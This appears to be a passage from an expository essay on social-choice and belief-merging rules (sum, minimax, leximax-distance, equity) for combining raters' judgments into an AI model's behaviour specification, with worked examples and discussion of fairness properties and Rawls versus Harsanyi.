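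With nine raters against one, the approximation is as bad as it can be. Either judgment, 1111 or 0000, has a worst distance of 4, while the best possible is 2. In the nurse's case, any rater's judgment is already optimal. A developer can improve the odds of a good choice by comparing every pair of raters' judgments and choosing the judgment with the smallest worst distance. With 1,000 raters, this takes 499,500 comparisons, which any computer can do quickly.

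The same idea works less well for committees, because their size is usually fixed. Cygan and colleagues describe a method by LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta that starts with any ballot and adds or removes candidates until the committee has the right size. The resulting committee's worst distance is at most three times the smallest possible. Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis reduced the factor to two. Byrka and Sornat (2014), in *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting*, then found a method that, for any ε above zero, finds a committee whose worst distance is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. For a fixed ε, its running time is polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates.

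This approximation has limited practical use. The running time of Cygan and colleagues' faster version grows as the number of voters raised to a power proportional to (1/ε²) × log(1/ε). To get within 10% of the optimum (ε = 0.1), that power is about 230 times some constant, so nobody could run it on a real panel. Approximation also helps little when distances are small. If the smallest possible maximum distance is 5, the next possible value is 6, which is 20% more, so a result within 10% would have to be exact.

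Exact methods are more promising when the raters largely agree. For Closest String on strings of 0s and 1s, Ma and Sun found an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the worst distance but only polynomially with the number of clauses and raters. A long specification could therefore be manageable if no rater needs to lose more than a few clauses. Cygan and colleagues show that no algorithm can be this fast when the committee's size is fixed in advance, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. A developer who decided beforehand how many permissions to grant would face this harder version.

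In practice, a developer would probably give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Ponce, Puerto and colleagues (2020), in *Approval voting problem under the k-centrum criterion*, write the sum and minimax rules for committees as mixed integer linear programs, which minimise a quantity subject to linear constraints and require some of the variables to be whole numbers. For a specification, let s₁ be 1 if it accepts clause one and 0 if it rejects it, and so on. The distance from a rater who judges 1010 is then

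(1 − s₁) + s₂ + (1 − s₃) + s₄

The solver finds the smallest number z for which every rater's distance is at most z and all the links hold. This needs one constraint for each distinct judgment, so 1,000 raters who all give different judgments add 1,000 constraints.

Answer set programming is an alternative in which the developer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. De Haan and Slavkovik wrote such a program for MaxHam, and Botan and colleagues adapted it for their equity rule. In the adapted program, one line defines the largest distance from the result to any rater and another sets the quantity to minimise. Botan and colleagues also show how to add a second, lower-priority objective that only breaks ties on the first. A developer could use this to minimise the largest distance first and the total distance second. In the two examples of the leximax-distance rule,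 the program would return 1111 and 111000, but with four independent clauses and nine raters against one, all six specifications would still be tied at a total of 20.

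## Which rule protects the least satisfied party?

When nine raters accept all four clauses and a tenth rejects them all, the tenth rater loses four clauses under the sum rule and two under the minimax rule. Botan and colleagues define a general test for this kind of protection, which they call the maximin property. A specification S fails the test if there is a feasible specification S′ and a rater j such that

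H(S′, Jᵢ) < H(S, Jⱼ) for every rater i

A rule has the maximin property if it never returns a specification S when another specification S′ has a smaller worst distance.

The minimax rule protects the least satisfied party by definition, since it minimises the worst distance between the result and any party's judgments. The sum rule does not, because it returns 1111 even though 1100 has a smaller worst distance. Any rule that gives this protection must choose from the minimax rule's results, as the leximax-distance rule does.

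### How far the sum rule can leave someone behind

The sum rule ignores who bears the distance, but there is a limit to how badly it can treat anyone. Let S be a specification that the sum rule returns, and let O be one that the minimax rule returns, with worst distance d. The total for S is no larger than the total for O, so at least one rater, say Ann, is no farther from S than from O. Ann is therefore within d of both. One way to get from S to any other rater's judgment is to go through Ann's judgment and then through O, and the direct distance can't be longer:

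H(S, Jᵢ) ≤ H(S, J_Ann) + H(J_Ann, O) + H(O, Jᵢ) ≤ d + d + d = 3d

The sum rule's worst distance is therefore at most three times the best possible. This also holds when clauses are linked, because the argument doesn't depend on which specifications are feasible.

In *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting*, Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis prove a slightly tighter limit, a factor of 3 − 2/(k + 1), for committees of a fixed size k. In one of their examples, four voters choose two of five candidates, with ballots 11001, 11000, 11110 and 00111. The sum rule elects the first two candidates, which leaves the voters at distances 1, 0, 2 and 5. Electing the first and third instead gives distances of 3, 2, 2 and 3. This lowers the worst distance from 5 to 3 and raises the total from 8 to 10, which looks like a good trade.

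The factor can come close to three. Suppose seven raters judge five independent clauses:

| Raters | Judgment | Distance from 11100 | Distance from 00000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11000 | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 10100 | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 01100 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 00011 | 5 | 2 |

Four of the seven raters accept each of the first three clauses, so the sum rule returns 11100 and the last rater loses all five clauses. That is 2.5 times as many as under the minimax rule, which returns 00000 and makes everyone lose two. In a larger version, many raters each accept ten of the same nineteen clauses, with their support spread evenly, and one rater accepts ten other clauses. That rater loses 29 clauses under the sum rule, even though another outcome would have left nobody losing more than ten.

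This is a weak guarantee, because adopting any one rater's judgment leaves the least satisfied rater at most twice as far from the result as the minimax rule would. The sum rule can exceed that bound because it may return a specification that no rater holds.

A developer may care more about the unhappiest tenth of the panel than about one unhappy rater. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) introduces the fairness ratio, which compares, for every group size k, the total distance of the k worst-off voters under the chosen candidate with the smallest such total under any candidate. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (2018) shows that in single-winner elections the fairness ratio is always less than the distortion plus 2, where distortion is the factor by which a candidate's total distance to all voters can exceed the smallest possible total. A candidate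 with the smallest total has a distortion of 1, so its fairness ratio is below 3.

The same limit applies to specifications. Let O now be the best specification for the k worst-off raters. The raters' average distance from S is no larger than their average distance from O, so the distance between S and O is at most twice the average distance from O. Replacing O with S therefore adds at most that much to any rater's distance. The k worst-off raters are, on average, at least as far from O as raters overall, so their combined distance can at most triple.

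### The most distant judgment

The minimax rule gives a minority the same protection whatever its size. If one group wants 1111 and the other wants 0000, each gets two of the four clauses, whether the split is 99 to 1, 9 to 1 or 6 to 4. The sum rule gives the minority none in all three cases. Dividing the clauses in proportion to group size would give the minority 0.04, 0.4 and 1.6 clauses respectively.

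Averaging the raters' preferences isn't proportional either. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises a study of a method for deciding what a self-driving car should do when an accident is unavoidable. The method represents each person's preferences as a list of numbers, averages the lists and uses the average to decide every case. If 30% of people disagree with the rest, fewer than 30% of decisions go their way, and the share can be close to zero when the two groups want nearly opposite things. In the extreme case, where the majority's list is u and the minority's is −u, the average is 0.7u − 0.3u = 0.4u, which ranks every pair of options as the majority does.

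Under the minimax rule, a large minority can even lose clauses because of a single outlier. Suppose 100 raters judge six independent clauses:

| Raters | Judgment | Distance under the sum rule (111111) | Distance under the minimax rule (such as 111001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 111111 | 0 | 2 |
| 39 | 111110 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 000001 | 5 | 3 |

The 39 raters disagree with the 60 only about the sixth clause. The minimax rule returns ten specifications, each of which accepts the sixth clause and exactly three of the other five. The 39 still don't get their way on the sixth clause, and they also lose two clauses that they and the 60 both accept. A developer would therefore mislead people by describing the minimax rule as a protection for minorities. The rule protects whoever is farthest away, and that may not include most members of a minority.

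The rule also doesn't account for how strongly raters feel about each clause. With nine raters against one, it treats 1100 and 0011 as equally good for the tenth rater. If that rater feels strongly about drug harm-reduction advice and hardly cares about the other three clauses, then 0011, which permits the advice, is nearly as bad as 1111. A rater who loses only one clause might be the least satisfied person on the panel, but the rule doesn't protect them if someone else has lost three trivial ones.

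### Equal dissatisfaction

The minimax rule can leave some raters much happier than others. In the six-clause example from the discussion of ties, the leximax-distance rule, a form of minimax, returned a specification at distances 3, 3 and 0 from the raters. Botan and colleagues therefore propose a separate property, equity, which requires the smallest possible gap between the most and least satisfied raters. The equity rule, or MaxEq, returns every feasible specification with the smallest gap.

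They show with a small example that no rule can have both properties. Two raters judge six clauses as 110000 and 001100, and the links leave four feasible specifications:

| Specification | Distance from 110000 | Distance from 001100 | Worst distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110000 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 001100 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 010000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 111111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The minimax rule returns 010000 and the equity rule returns 111111. Both raters are closer to 010000, so the equity rule makes each of them worse off to make them equal, which philosophers call levelling down.

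Botan and colleagues accept this consequence in some settings. They imagine a kindergarten teacher who wants to buy toys without causing envy, because she will have to deal with the quarrels. If the children disagree a lot, she may end up with toys that none of them really likes. A developer could face a similar problem with clauses about political content. If supporters of one party lose one clause and supporters of the other lose three, the second group may call the assistant biased, and it might not help to tell them that each group would otherwise have lost four. Even so, neither group seems to have a reason to want that alternative once they have seen the table.

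The equity rule has another fault that matters more in practice. If all the raters hold the same judgment, they are equally far from any given specification, so every gap is 0 and the rule returns every specification, including the exact opposite of what they asked for. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) notes that a rule which can pass over a unanimous choice has an infinite approximation ratio for the minimax objective, because the smallest possible worst distance is 0 and the rule's is above 0. So the equity rule has no bound like the sum rule's factor of three. In the nurse's case it ties all four feasible specifications, since each has a gap of 2, so it can't exclude 000, which both other rules reject. A developer who wants equality should at least break ties by the smallest worst distance, a refinement that Botan and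 colleagues include in their program. This fixes the unanimous case but not the levelling down.

### Fairness between two raters

Economists have more limited tests of fairness, which compare two outcomes that differ for only two people. *On Egalitarian Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) adapts two of them to merging.

Sen–Hammond equity applies when one rater is better off than another under both specifications, switching from S to S′ hurts the better-off rater and helps the worse-off one, and everyone else's distance stays the same. It requires S′ to count as at least as good as S, however much the better-off rater loses, so a rule that returns S must also return S′. For example, if S puts the two raters at distances 0 and 10, and S′ puts them at 8 and 9, S′ must count as at least as good, although one rater loses eight clauses for the other to gain one. The sum rule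 fails the condition because it prefers a total of 10 to a total of 17.

The Pigou–Dalton principle sets a stricter limit on the better-off rater's loss, because it applies only when the worse-off rater gains exactly as much as the better-off one loses and doesn't overtake them. It then requires S′ to be strictly better, so a rule can't return both. Everaere, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2024), in *Weighted Merging Operators*, give the example of five agents at distances 10, 8, 5, 12 and 15 under one result and 10, 8, 8, 12 and 12 under another. The principle favours the second result, which is three clauses closer to the last agent and three clauses further from the third. Both totals are 50, so the sum rule ranks the two results equally and violates the principle.

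The minimax rule would choose correctly there, since 12 is less than 15, but it fails when a third rater determines the worst distance. Botan and colleagues give a profile in which two specifications leave three raters at these distances:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| S′ | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Pigou–Dalton requires S′ to beat S, but the minimax rule returns both S and S′ because each has a worst distance of 6. The leximax-distance rule returns only S′, because its distances of 6, 4, 4 come before S's 6, 6, 2. This rule satisfies both Pigou–Dalton and the maximin property in general, so Botan and colleagues' conclusion from this profile that no rule can satisfy both is too broad.

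The equity rule can also miss such improvements, although Botan and colleagues describe Pigou–Dalton as a weaker version of their equity property. If four raters are at 0, 2, 6 and 10 under one specification and at 0, 4, 4 and 10 under another, the gap between the highest and lowest values is 10 in both cases, so the rule ranks the two specifications equally.

| Rule | Maximin | Sen–Hammond | Pigou–Dalton |
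|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximax-distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equity | No | Yes | No |

In their 2014 paper, Everaere and colleagues disagree with one entry, stating that the plain maximum fails Sen–Hammond. They offer the distances 0, 4, 4, 7 and 0, 3, 4, 8 as a counterexample. But the condition favours the first list, and so does the maximum, since 7 is less than 8. Botan and colleagues prove that every rule with the maximin property satisfies Sen–Hammond.

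Everaere and colleagues' main theorem is unaffected. Among operators that satisfy the standard merging postulates and always treat a result as worse if one rater's distance from it grows while the others' distances stay the same, only the leximax-distance rule satisfies Sen–Hammond. Anyone who accepts Sen–Hammond will therefore find that rule hard to avoid, but the example of 8 and 9 against 0 and 10 is a good reason not to accept it. Pigou–Dalton is much easier to defend, since it never requires anyone to give up more than somebody else gains.

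### Should the worst off come first?

Botan and colleagues base the maximin property on the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule and choose the option with the best worst outcome. For the ten raters, this rule favours 1100, where the worst-off rater loses two clauses, over 1111, where the worst-off rater loses four.

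The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. He assumed that people behind the veil would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone and would maximise their expected utility. Someone equally likely to be any of the ten raters expects to lose 4/10 = 0.4 clauses under 1111 and is certain to lose two under 1100. If every clause matters equally to everyone, minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising the total distance, so Harsanyi's reasoning leads to the sum rule. Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that following maximin would lead to absurd decisions.

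With 999 raters against one, the minimax rule takes two clauses from each of the 999, or 1,998 in all, to spare the dissenter the loss of two. A defender of maximin can reply that no one person bears the total loss of 1,998. Each of the 999 loses two clauses, while the dissenter would otherwise have lost four, so a developer who compares complaints one at a time will find the dissenter's the largest. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that maximin justifies a decision to every party involved. But if the number of people affected never matters, the 999 would also have to give up two clauses each to spare the dissenter the loss of a third clause, which is difficult to justify to any of them.

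The essay also argues that maximin needs less information, because it is easier to identify and avoid the worst outcomes than to add up everyone's utility. This is partly true for specifications, because a developer using the minimax rule doesn't need to know how many people hold each judgment. But the developer can hardly know that it has found the most extreme view among millions of users.

Rawls might not have supported this use of his argument. According to *Avoiding Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, he sought principles for the basic structure of society and its distribution of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. He criticised extending maximin to distributive questions in general because of its counterintuitive implications. Whether an assistant may swear on request is clearly not part of the basic structure. Rules about medical or legal information might come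 closer if many people had no other way to get it.

Rawls also defines the worst off differently, as the people with the fewest primary goods. The minimax rule protects the person whose opinion is farthest from the result, who may be perfectly comfortable. Under 1111, the tenth rater can avoid profanity and drug advice by not asking for them. Under 1100, a drug user who needed harm-reduction advice would not get it, and may well be one of the other nine raters. The moral case for helping the worst off therefore supports the minimax rule only to the extent that having clauses decided against them makes people badly off.

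A third position is relative prioritarianism, which Buchak defends in *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. It counts everyone's well-being but gives more weight to that of the relatively worse off. A developer who adopted it could favour the dissenter against nine raters but not against 999. Someone would have to decide how much more weight the worse off should get, a decision that Rawls and Harsanyi both avoid.

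A more practical reason to protect the least satisfied party is that it may leave. Everaere and colleagues observe in a 2014 paper that sensors and databases have to accept the result of a merge, but autonomous agents can reject one that is too far from their own position. A hospital group or a regulator on a stakeholder panel could do the same, so a developer that needs every member to sign has a good reason to keep the largest distance small. This reason is weaker for a panel of paid annotators, who don't have to endorse the specification.

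The same paper distinguishes merging to find the truth from merging to represent a group's opinions. If each rater is independently more likely to be right than wrong about a question of fact, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Everaere and colleagues consider only majority operators natural for finding the truth. Egalitarian operators are useful for representing opinions. A single clause can involve both facts and opinions. Raters may reject drug harm-reduction advice because they think it increases drug use, which evidence could settle, or because they think an assistant should have nothing to do with drugs. A developer that asks raters only for a 0 or a 1 can't tell which of these objections it is protecting.

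## Where is majority preservation lost?

To protect the tenth rater, the minimax rule rejects two of the four clauses, even though each clause has nine supporters out of ten and no link prevents a developer from accepting all four. The rule therefore lacks majority preservation, the property of returning the majority specification whenever that specification is feasible.

An even number of raters can split equally on a clause, so Lang and colleagues collect only the answers, acceptances or rejections, that more than half of the raters give. If at least one feasible specification contains all of these answers, a majority-preserving rule must return every such specification and nothing else. A weakly majority-preserving rule must also return all of them, but may add others. For example, if two raters judge two independent clauses as 11 and 10, they agree on the first clause and split on the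 second, so a majority-preserving rule returns both 11 and 10.

Botan and colleagues call such rules majoritarian and count a tie as a rejection. In the same example, a majoritarian rule would have to return 10 alone. The sum rule returns both specifications, since each has a total distance of 1. Read literally, their definition therefore excludes the sum rule, although they list it as majoritarian. The first definition suits behaviour specifications better, because a drafter can word the same clause as a permission or a prohibition, and the wording shouldn't decide a tie. With an odd number of raters, the two definitions are equivalent.

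In the nurse's case, the majority specification is 110, which is infeasible, so a rule could return any of the four feasible specifications without violating majority preservation.

### The Condorcet principle

The property generalises an old idea about elections, the Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Slavkovik gives an example in which five voters rank four options as acdb, bcda, dacb, abdc and dacb. Option d is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. The Borda count, which gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, elects a instead, with 10 points to d's 9. Slavkovik calls a voting rule Condorcet-preserving if it elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one, so the Borda count is not Condorcet-preserving.

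When the clauses have the form "a is above b", the majority specification in this example is the ranking dacb. The majorities don't form a cycle, so a majority-preserving rule must return dacb. The minimax rule doesn't return it, because dacb disagrees with the second voter's ranking on five of the six pairs, while dbac disagrees with no voter's ranking on more than four.

If the links require a full ranking, majority preservation does not apply to profiles that have a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the other options. Lang and colleagues also consider looser links, which require only that some option be above all the others. They describe the resulting condition, which covers every profile with a Condorcet winner, as slightly stronger than the usual Condorcet principle.

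### Why the sum rule has the property

A specification's total distance is the number of raters who disagree with it on each clause, summed over all clauses. If a clause has a majority, fewer than half of the raters disagree with the majority answer and more than half disagree with the other. If a clause is tied, exactly half disagree with either answer. A specification that follows every majority therefore has the smallest possible total, and one that goes against even one majority has a larger total. So if any feasible specifications follow every majority, the sum rule returns exactly those.

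### Why egalitarian rules can't have it

Two opposed blocs are enough to show that the property is incompatible with the maximin property, which requires the smallest possible worst distance, and with the equity property, which requires the smallest possible gap between the most and least satisfied raters. Suppose two raters judge two independent clauses as 11 and a third judges them as 00:

| Specification | Distance from the two raters | Distance from the third | Worst distance | Gap |
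|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 or 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The majority specification is 11. No rule with the maximin property can return it, because 10 has a smaller worst distance, and no rule with the equity property can return it, because 10 has a smaller gap.

With only one rater on each side, both clauses are tied, and majority preservation requires a rule to return all four specifications. The minimax rule returns only 10 and 01, so it violates the property here too. This violation seems harmless, because all four specifications have a total distance of 2 and the minimax rule breaks the sum rule's tie in favour of the two that are equally distant from both raters' judgments.

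Lang and colleagues prove that the minimax rule, which minimises the largest distance to any rater, fails majority preservation under every distance measure. Under most measures, it also fails the weak version. Their proof uses five raters, three of whom hold the same judgment. With Hamming distance, for example, the raters could judge two clauses as 11, 11, 11, 10 and 00. The majority specification, 11, is at distance 2 from the last rater, while 10 is within 1 of everyone, so the minimax rule returns only 10, the judgment of a single rater.

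The weak version holds only under a distance where two specifications are never both closer to a third than to each other. The drastic distance, which is 0 between identical specifications and 1 between different ones, meets this condition. Under it, every feasible specification has a worst distance of 1 unless the raters are unanimous. The results then include the majority specification if it is feasible, but they also include every other feasible specification, so they don't help a developer choose.

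### What the majority loses

In the example of nine raters against one, the minimax rule raises the total distance from 4 to 20, because nine raters each lose two clauses and one gains two.

More generally, suppose there are n raters and an even number m of independent clauses, and one rater disagrees with all the others on every clause. The majority specification has a total distance of m, because only the dissenter disagrees with it. The minimax specification differs from each rater's judgments on half of the clauses, so its total distance is n × m/2. This is n/2 times the majority total, however many clauses there are. The factor is 5 with ten raters and 500 with 1,000.

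The factor is much smaller when the minority is large. For 100 raters in two opposed blocs and four independent clauses, the totals are:

| Size of the blocs | Total under the sum rule | Total under the minimax rule | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 1 | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 40 | 200 | 5 |
| 60 and 40 | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| 51 and 49 | 196 | 200 | 1.02 |

Giving up the majority specification is a small loss when the minority is nearly as large as the majority, but a large one when a single person disagrees with everyone else.

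For any profile of n raters, with or without links, the minimax rule's total distance is at most n times the sum rule's. Let d be the smallest possible worst distance. If one rater's judgment were used as the specification, its worst distance would be at least d, so at least one other rater is at least d away from it. Any specification's distances to those two raters add up to at least d, so the sum rule's total is also at least d. The minimax rule's total is at most n × d, because no rater is more than d away from its result.

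By comparison, the sum rule's worst distance is at most three times the smallest possible, whatever the size of the panel. With a large panel, the minimax rule can therefore raise the total distance above its minimum by a much larger factor than the sum rule can raise the worst-off rater's distance.

### When the two rules agree

The majority specification is sometimes also the fairest compromise. In the six-clause example with judgments 000000, 111111 and 111000, the leximax-distance rule returned 111000. This is also the majority specification, because two of the three raters accept each of the first three clauses and two reject each of the last three. The sum rule returns it too, with a total distance of 6.

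A developer can test for this kind of agreement without running the minimax rule. No specification's worst distance can be less than half the distance between the two raters who are farthest apart. If the majority specification is feasible and its worst distance equals this lower limit, it is one of the minimax rule's results. Here those two raters differ on six clauses, so the limit is 3, and 111000 is at distance 3 from each of them.

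Changing a single judgment can end the agreement. Suppose the third rater also accepts the fourth clause and judges 111100. The majority specification becomes 111100, which is at distance 4 from the strictest rater, so the minimax rule excludes it. The leximax-distance rule returns the four specifications that accept exactly three of the first four clauses, each at distances 3, 3 and 1 from the raters. Their total distance is 7, only one more than the majority specification's, but the developer must reject one of four clauses that two of the three raters accept, and has no basis for choosing which.

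Breaking ties by the second-largest distance can help. When the four permissions came only as a package, it left 1111 as the sole result. But the leximax-distance rule chooses only among the specifications with the smallest worst distance, so it can't bring back a majority specification that the minimax rule has excluded, such as 111100 in this example or 1111 when the four permissions are independent.

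### Clauses that everyone accepts

When clauses are independent, the minimax rule never rejects a clause that every rater accepts. Such a rejection would be hard to defend. If a specification did reject a clause like this, accepting it instead would bring the specification one step closer to every rater and reduce its worst distance by 1, so the original specification couldn't have been a minimax result. The same argument works for clauses that every rater rejects and for the leximax-distance rule.

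It doesn't work for the equity rule, because bringing everyone one step closer leaves all the gaps unchanged.

The argument for the minimax rule can also fail when clauses are linked, because accepting the clause may require other changes. Lang and colleagues prove this with five clauses, the last of which holds exactly when the first four all have the same answer. In the example of nine raters against one, the fifth clause could be that the assistant treats persuasion, profanity, medical opinions and drug advice alike. The nine who would permit all four topics accept this clause (11111), and so does the tenth, who would permit none (00001).

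| Topics permitted | Fifth clause | Distance from each of the nine | Distance from the tenth | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The minimax rule returns the six specifications that permit two topics, and all six reject the one clause that everybody accepted. The total distance rises from 4 to 30, a factor of 7.5, so this factor can exceed n/2 when clauses are linked.

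The sum rule returns 11111 here. It preserves majorities, and a unanimous answer is also a majority answer, so it can drop a unanimous clause only when the majority specification is infeasible. Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre proved that this can happen. A set of thirteen clauses that Lang and colleagues use against a different rule shows it for both the sum rule and the minimax rule. Twelve of the clauses could be the measures in three rival safety packages for users under 18, with four measures in each package and none shared. The developer may adopt one complete package or none. The thirteenth clause is that the assistant has a package. Each of three raters favours a different package, so all three accept this clause.

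| Specification | Distances from the three raters | Total distance | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one package | 0, 8, 8 | 16 | 8 |
| No package | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 |

Both rules produce a specification with no package, which no rater wanted. To each rater, a rival package is wrong on eight measures (four missing and four unwanted), while having no package is wrong on only four measures and the thirteenth clause. A rater who would much prefer a rival package to nothing cannot express this, because Hamming distance gives the thirteenth clause the same weight as any single measure.

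A developer can prevent such results by making every unanimous answer compulsory before applying either rule. This is always possible, because each rater's own judgment is feasible and contains all the unanimous answers. With three packages, the developer would then have to choose one. In the five-clause example, only 11111 and 00001 would remain, and the leximax-distance rule would choose 11111. The tenth rater would therefore lose the rule's protection because of a clause they accepted.

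Slavkovik questions whether a rule should always keep unanimous answers. In one of her examples, a conclusion holds if at least one of four reasons does. Three raters all accept the conclusion, but each accepts a different reason, and nobody accepts the fourth. They might all want an assistant to refuse a request, one because it is illegal, another because it is dangerous and the third because it invades someone's privacy. Two of the three raters reject each of these reasons, so a majority vote on the reasons would reject them all, and the assistant would comply. The sum and leximax-distance rules both keep the refusal and adopt one of the three reasons, but they don't settle which one. The choice matters because the reason determines how the assistant should treat the next request. Keeping the refusal seems right when the raters have been asked about that specific request, but their agreement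 doesn't extend to other requests.

### A sum rule that loses the majority

The proof that the sum rule preserves majorities splits the total distance clause by clause, which not every distance allows. Duddy and Piggins proposed an alternative because Hamming distance can count a single change of mind several times when clauses are linked. Lang and colleagues call this alternative the geodesic distance.

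The geodesic distance depends on which specifications lie between others. A specification lies between two others if it contains every answer on which those two agree, which makes it a possible compromise. In a graph whose points are the feasible specifications, a line connects two points whenever no other feasible specification lies between them. The geodesic distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. In the nurse's case, 111 and 100 agree only on accepting p, and no other feasible specification accepts p, so their geodesic distance is 1, although their Hamming distance is 2. Specifications 100 and 010 agree only on rejecting r, which 000 also rejects, so 000 lies between them and their geodesic distance is 2.

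Lang and colleagues show that a rule which minimises the total geodesic distance can reject a feasible majority specification. Their example has six clauses. The first three could be whether the assistant may give individual advice on medicine (p), law (q) and money (r), and the other three whether it treats each pair of these topics alike. The answers on p, q and r determine the rest, so there are eight feasible specifications. Eleven raters judge them as follows:

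| Raters | p | q | r | p and q alike | p and r alike | q and r alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number accepting | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Each clause has majority support, and 111111 is feasible. But no feasible specification lies between any two others. For example, 111111 and 011001 agree on q and r, so a specification between them could vary only in p, and either value of p gives one of the same two specifications. Every pair is therefore at geodesic distance 1, and a specification's total distance is the number of raters who hold a different judgment. This total is 11 − 3 = 8 for 011001, 9 for each of the four judgments with two supporters, including 111111, and 11 for the three specifications that nobody holds.

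The rule returns 011001, which forbids individual medical advice although six of the eleven raters would allow it. With Hamming distance, the total distance is 27 for 111111 and 30 for 011001, so the sum rule returns 111111, the majority specification.

In this example, the geodesic distance turns the merging rule into a plurality vote, in which the most common complete judgment wins. Slavkovik notes that people intuitively see a decision as representative if it has plurality or majority support. The result is therefore not absurd, and the three majorities it overturns are only six to five. Still, eight of the eleven raters hold a different judgment from the winning one. A plurality vote is even less reliable for long specifications, because few raters will give the same answers to every clause.

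### Which other rules keep it

Lang and colleagues compare ten rules, seven of which preserve majorities. These seven return the same result whenever the majority specification is feasible and differ only in how they repair an infeasible one. On their profile of seventeen raters, the links exclude the majority specification, 11101. The seven rules return the following specifications instead, with the clauses in order from A to E:

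| Rule | How it resolves the contradiction | Result | Keeps unanimous clauses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal Condorcet | Keeps majority answers until no more will fit, in every possible way | 11111, 11001, 00101 | In at least one result |
| Maxcard Condorcet, or Slater | Keeps the largest number of majority answers | 11111, 11001 | Not always |
| Sum rule | Overturns majorities with the smallest total margin | 11111 | Not always |
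| Ranked agenda | Adopts the best-supported answers first and skips any that contradict them | 00101 | Always |
| LEXIMAX | Keeps the most answers at the highest level of support, then at the next | 00101 | Always |
| Young | Removes as few raters as possible | 00101, 00100 | Always |
| Minimal profile change | Changes as few individual answers as possible | 11111 | Not always |

The three rules that don't preserve majorities are the minimax rule, the geodesic version of the sum rule and a scoring rule that generalises the Borda count.

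A developer who cares about both majorities and unanimous clauses could choose the ranked agenda rule, LEXIMAX or the Young rule. The sum rule has an advantage over the other six that Lang and colleagues call reinforcement. If two panels share any results, the combined panel must get exactly those shared results. The plain minimax rule failed this condition in belief merging. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral rule for merging rankings that has reinforcement and also satisfies the Condorcet principle. A developer who used one of the other six rules might have to explain why a specification that both panels chose lost when the panels were combined.

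### A defect or the purpose?

Slavkovik describes majority-preserving rules as treating the majority's answers as the "ideal" collective judgment and adjusting them only when they conflict. On this view, the minimax rule is defective because it can reject the majority's answers even when they don't conflict. Lang and colleagues' comparison also favours the sum rule. Both rules keep their result when the developer duplicates the whole panel, and neither drops a clause because another rater has come to accept it, but only the sum rule satisfies majority preservation and reinforcement.

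But none of the properties in that comparison concerns the least satisfied rater. Lang and colleagues concede that their selection is somewhat arbitrary, and if the maximin property were added, each rule would have a property that the other lacks. Botan and colleagues, by contrast, see it as a drawback of majority rule that a strong enough majority can cancel out a minority's views, so for them an egalitarian rule has to depart from the majority to serve its purpose.

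Much of this dispute depends on whether fairness applies to each clause or to each person. Slavkovik reports that the sum rule satisfies agenda separability, meaning that merging two unlinked groups of clauses together gives the same result as merging them separately. The minimax rule lacks this property. If the developer in the ten-rater example applied the leximax-distance rule to each clause separately, it would accept each one by nine votes to one and end up with 1111. The tenth rater gains two clauses only because the developer merges all four at once.

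A critic can reasonably ask why losing on profanity and persuasion should give someone more influence over medical advice. The best reply is that a series of votes can each be fair and still leave the same people losing every time, which the developer can see only by adding up each person's losses. That reply is persuasive when 40 raters out of 100 would otherwise lose everything and sharing the losses raises the total loss by a quarter. It is much less persuasive when only one rater out of 100 would lose everything and sharing raises the total fiftyfold. The minimax rule returns the same specifications in both cases, so a developer who accepts the reply only in the first case needs a different rule.

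## How do the measure of disagreement and the wording of clauses change the result?

Either rule can produce a different specification if the developer measures disagreement differently or the drafter divides the subject into different clauses. Both choices affect the distances that the rule compares.

### All-or-nothing disagreement

Hamming distance gives a specification credit for nearly matching a rater's judgment, but the drastic distance is 1 for any difference. A specification's total drastic distance is therefore the number of raters whose judgment differs from it, so the sum rule becomes a plurality vote on complete judgments. The minimax rule, as before, ties every feasible specification unless the raters are unanimous.

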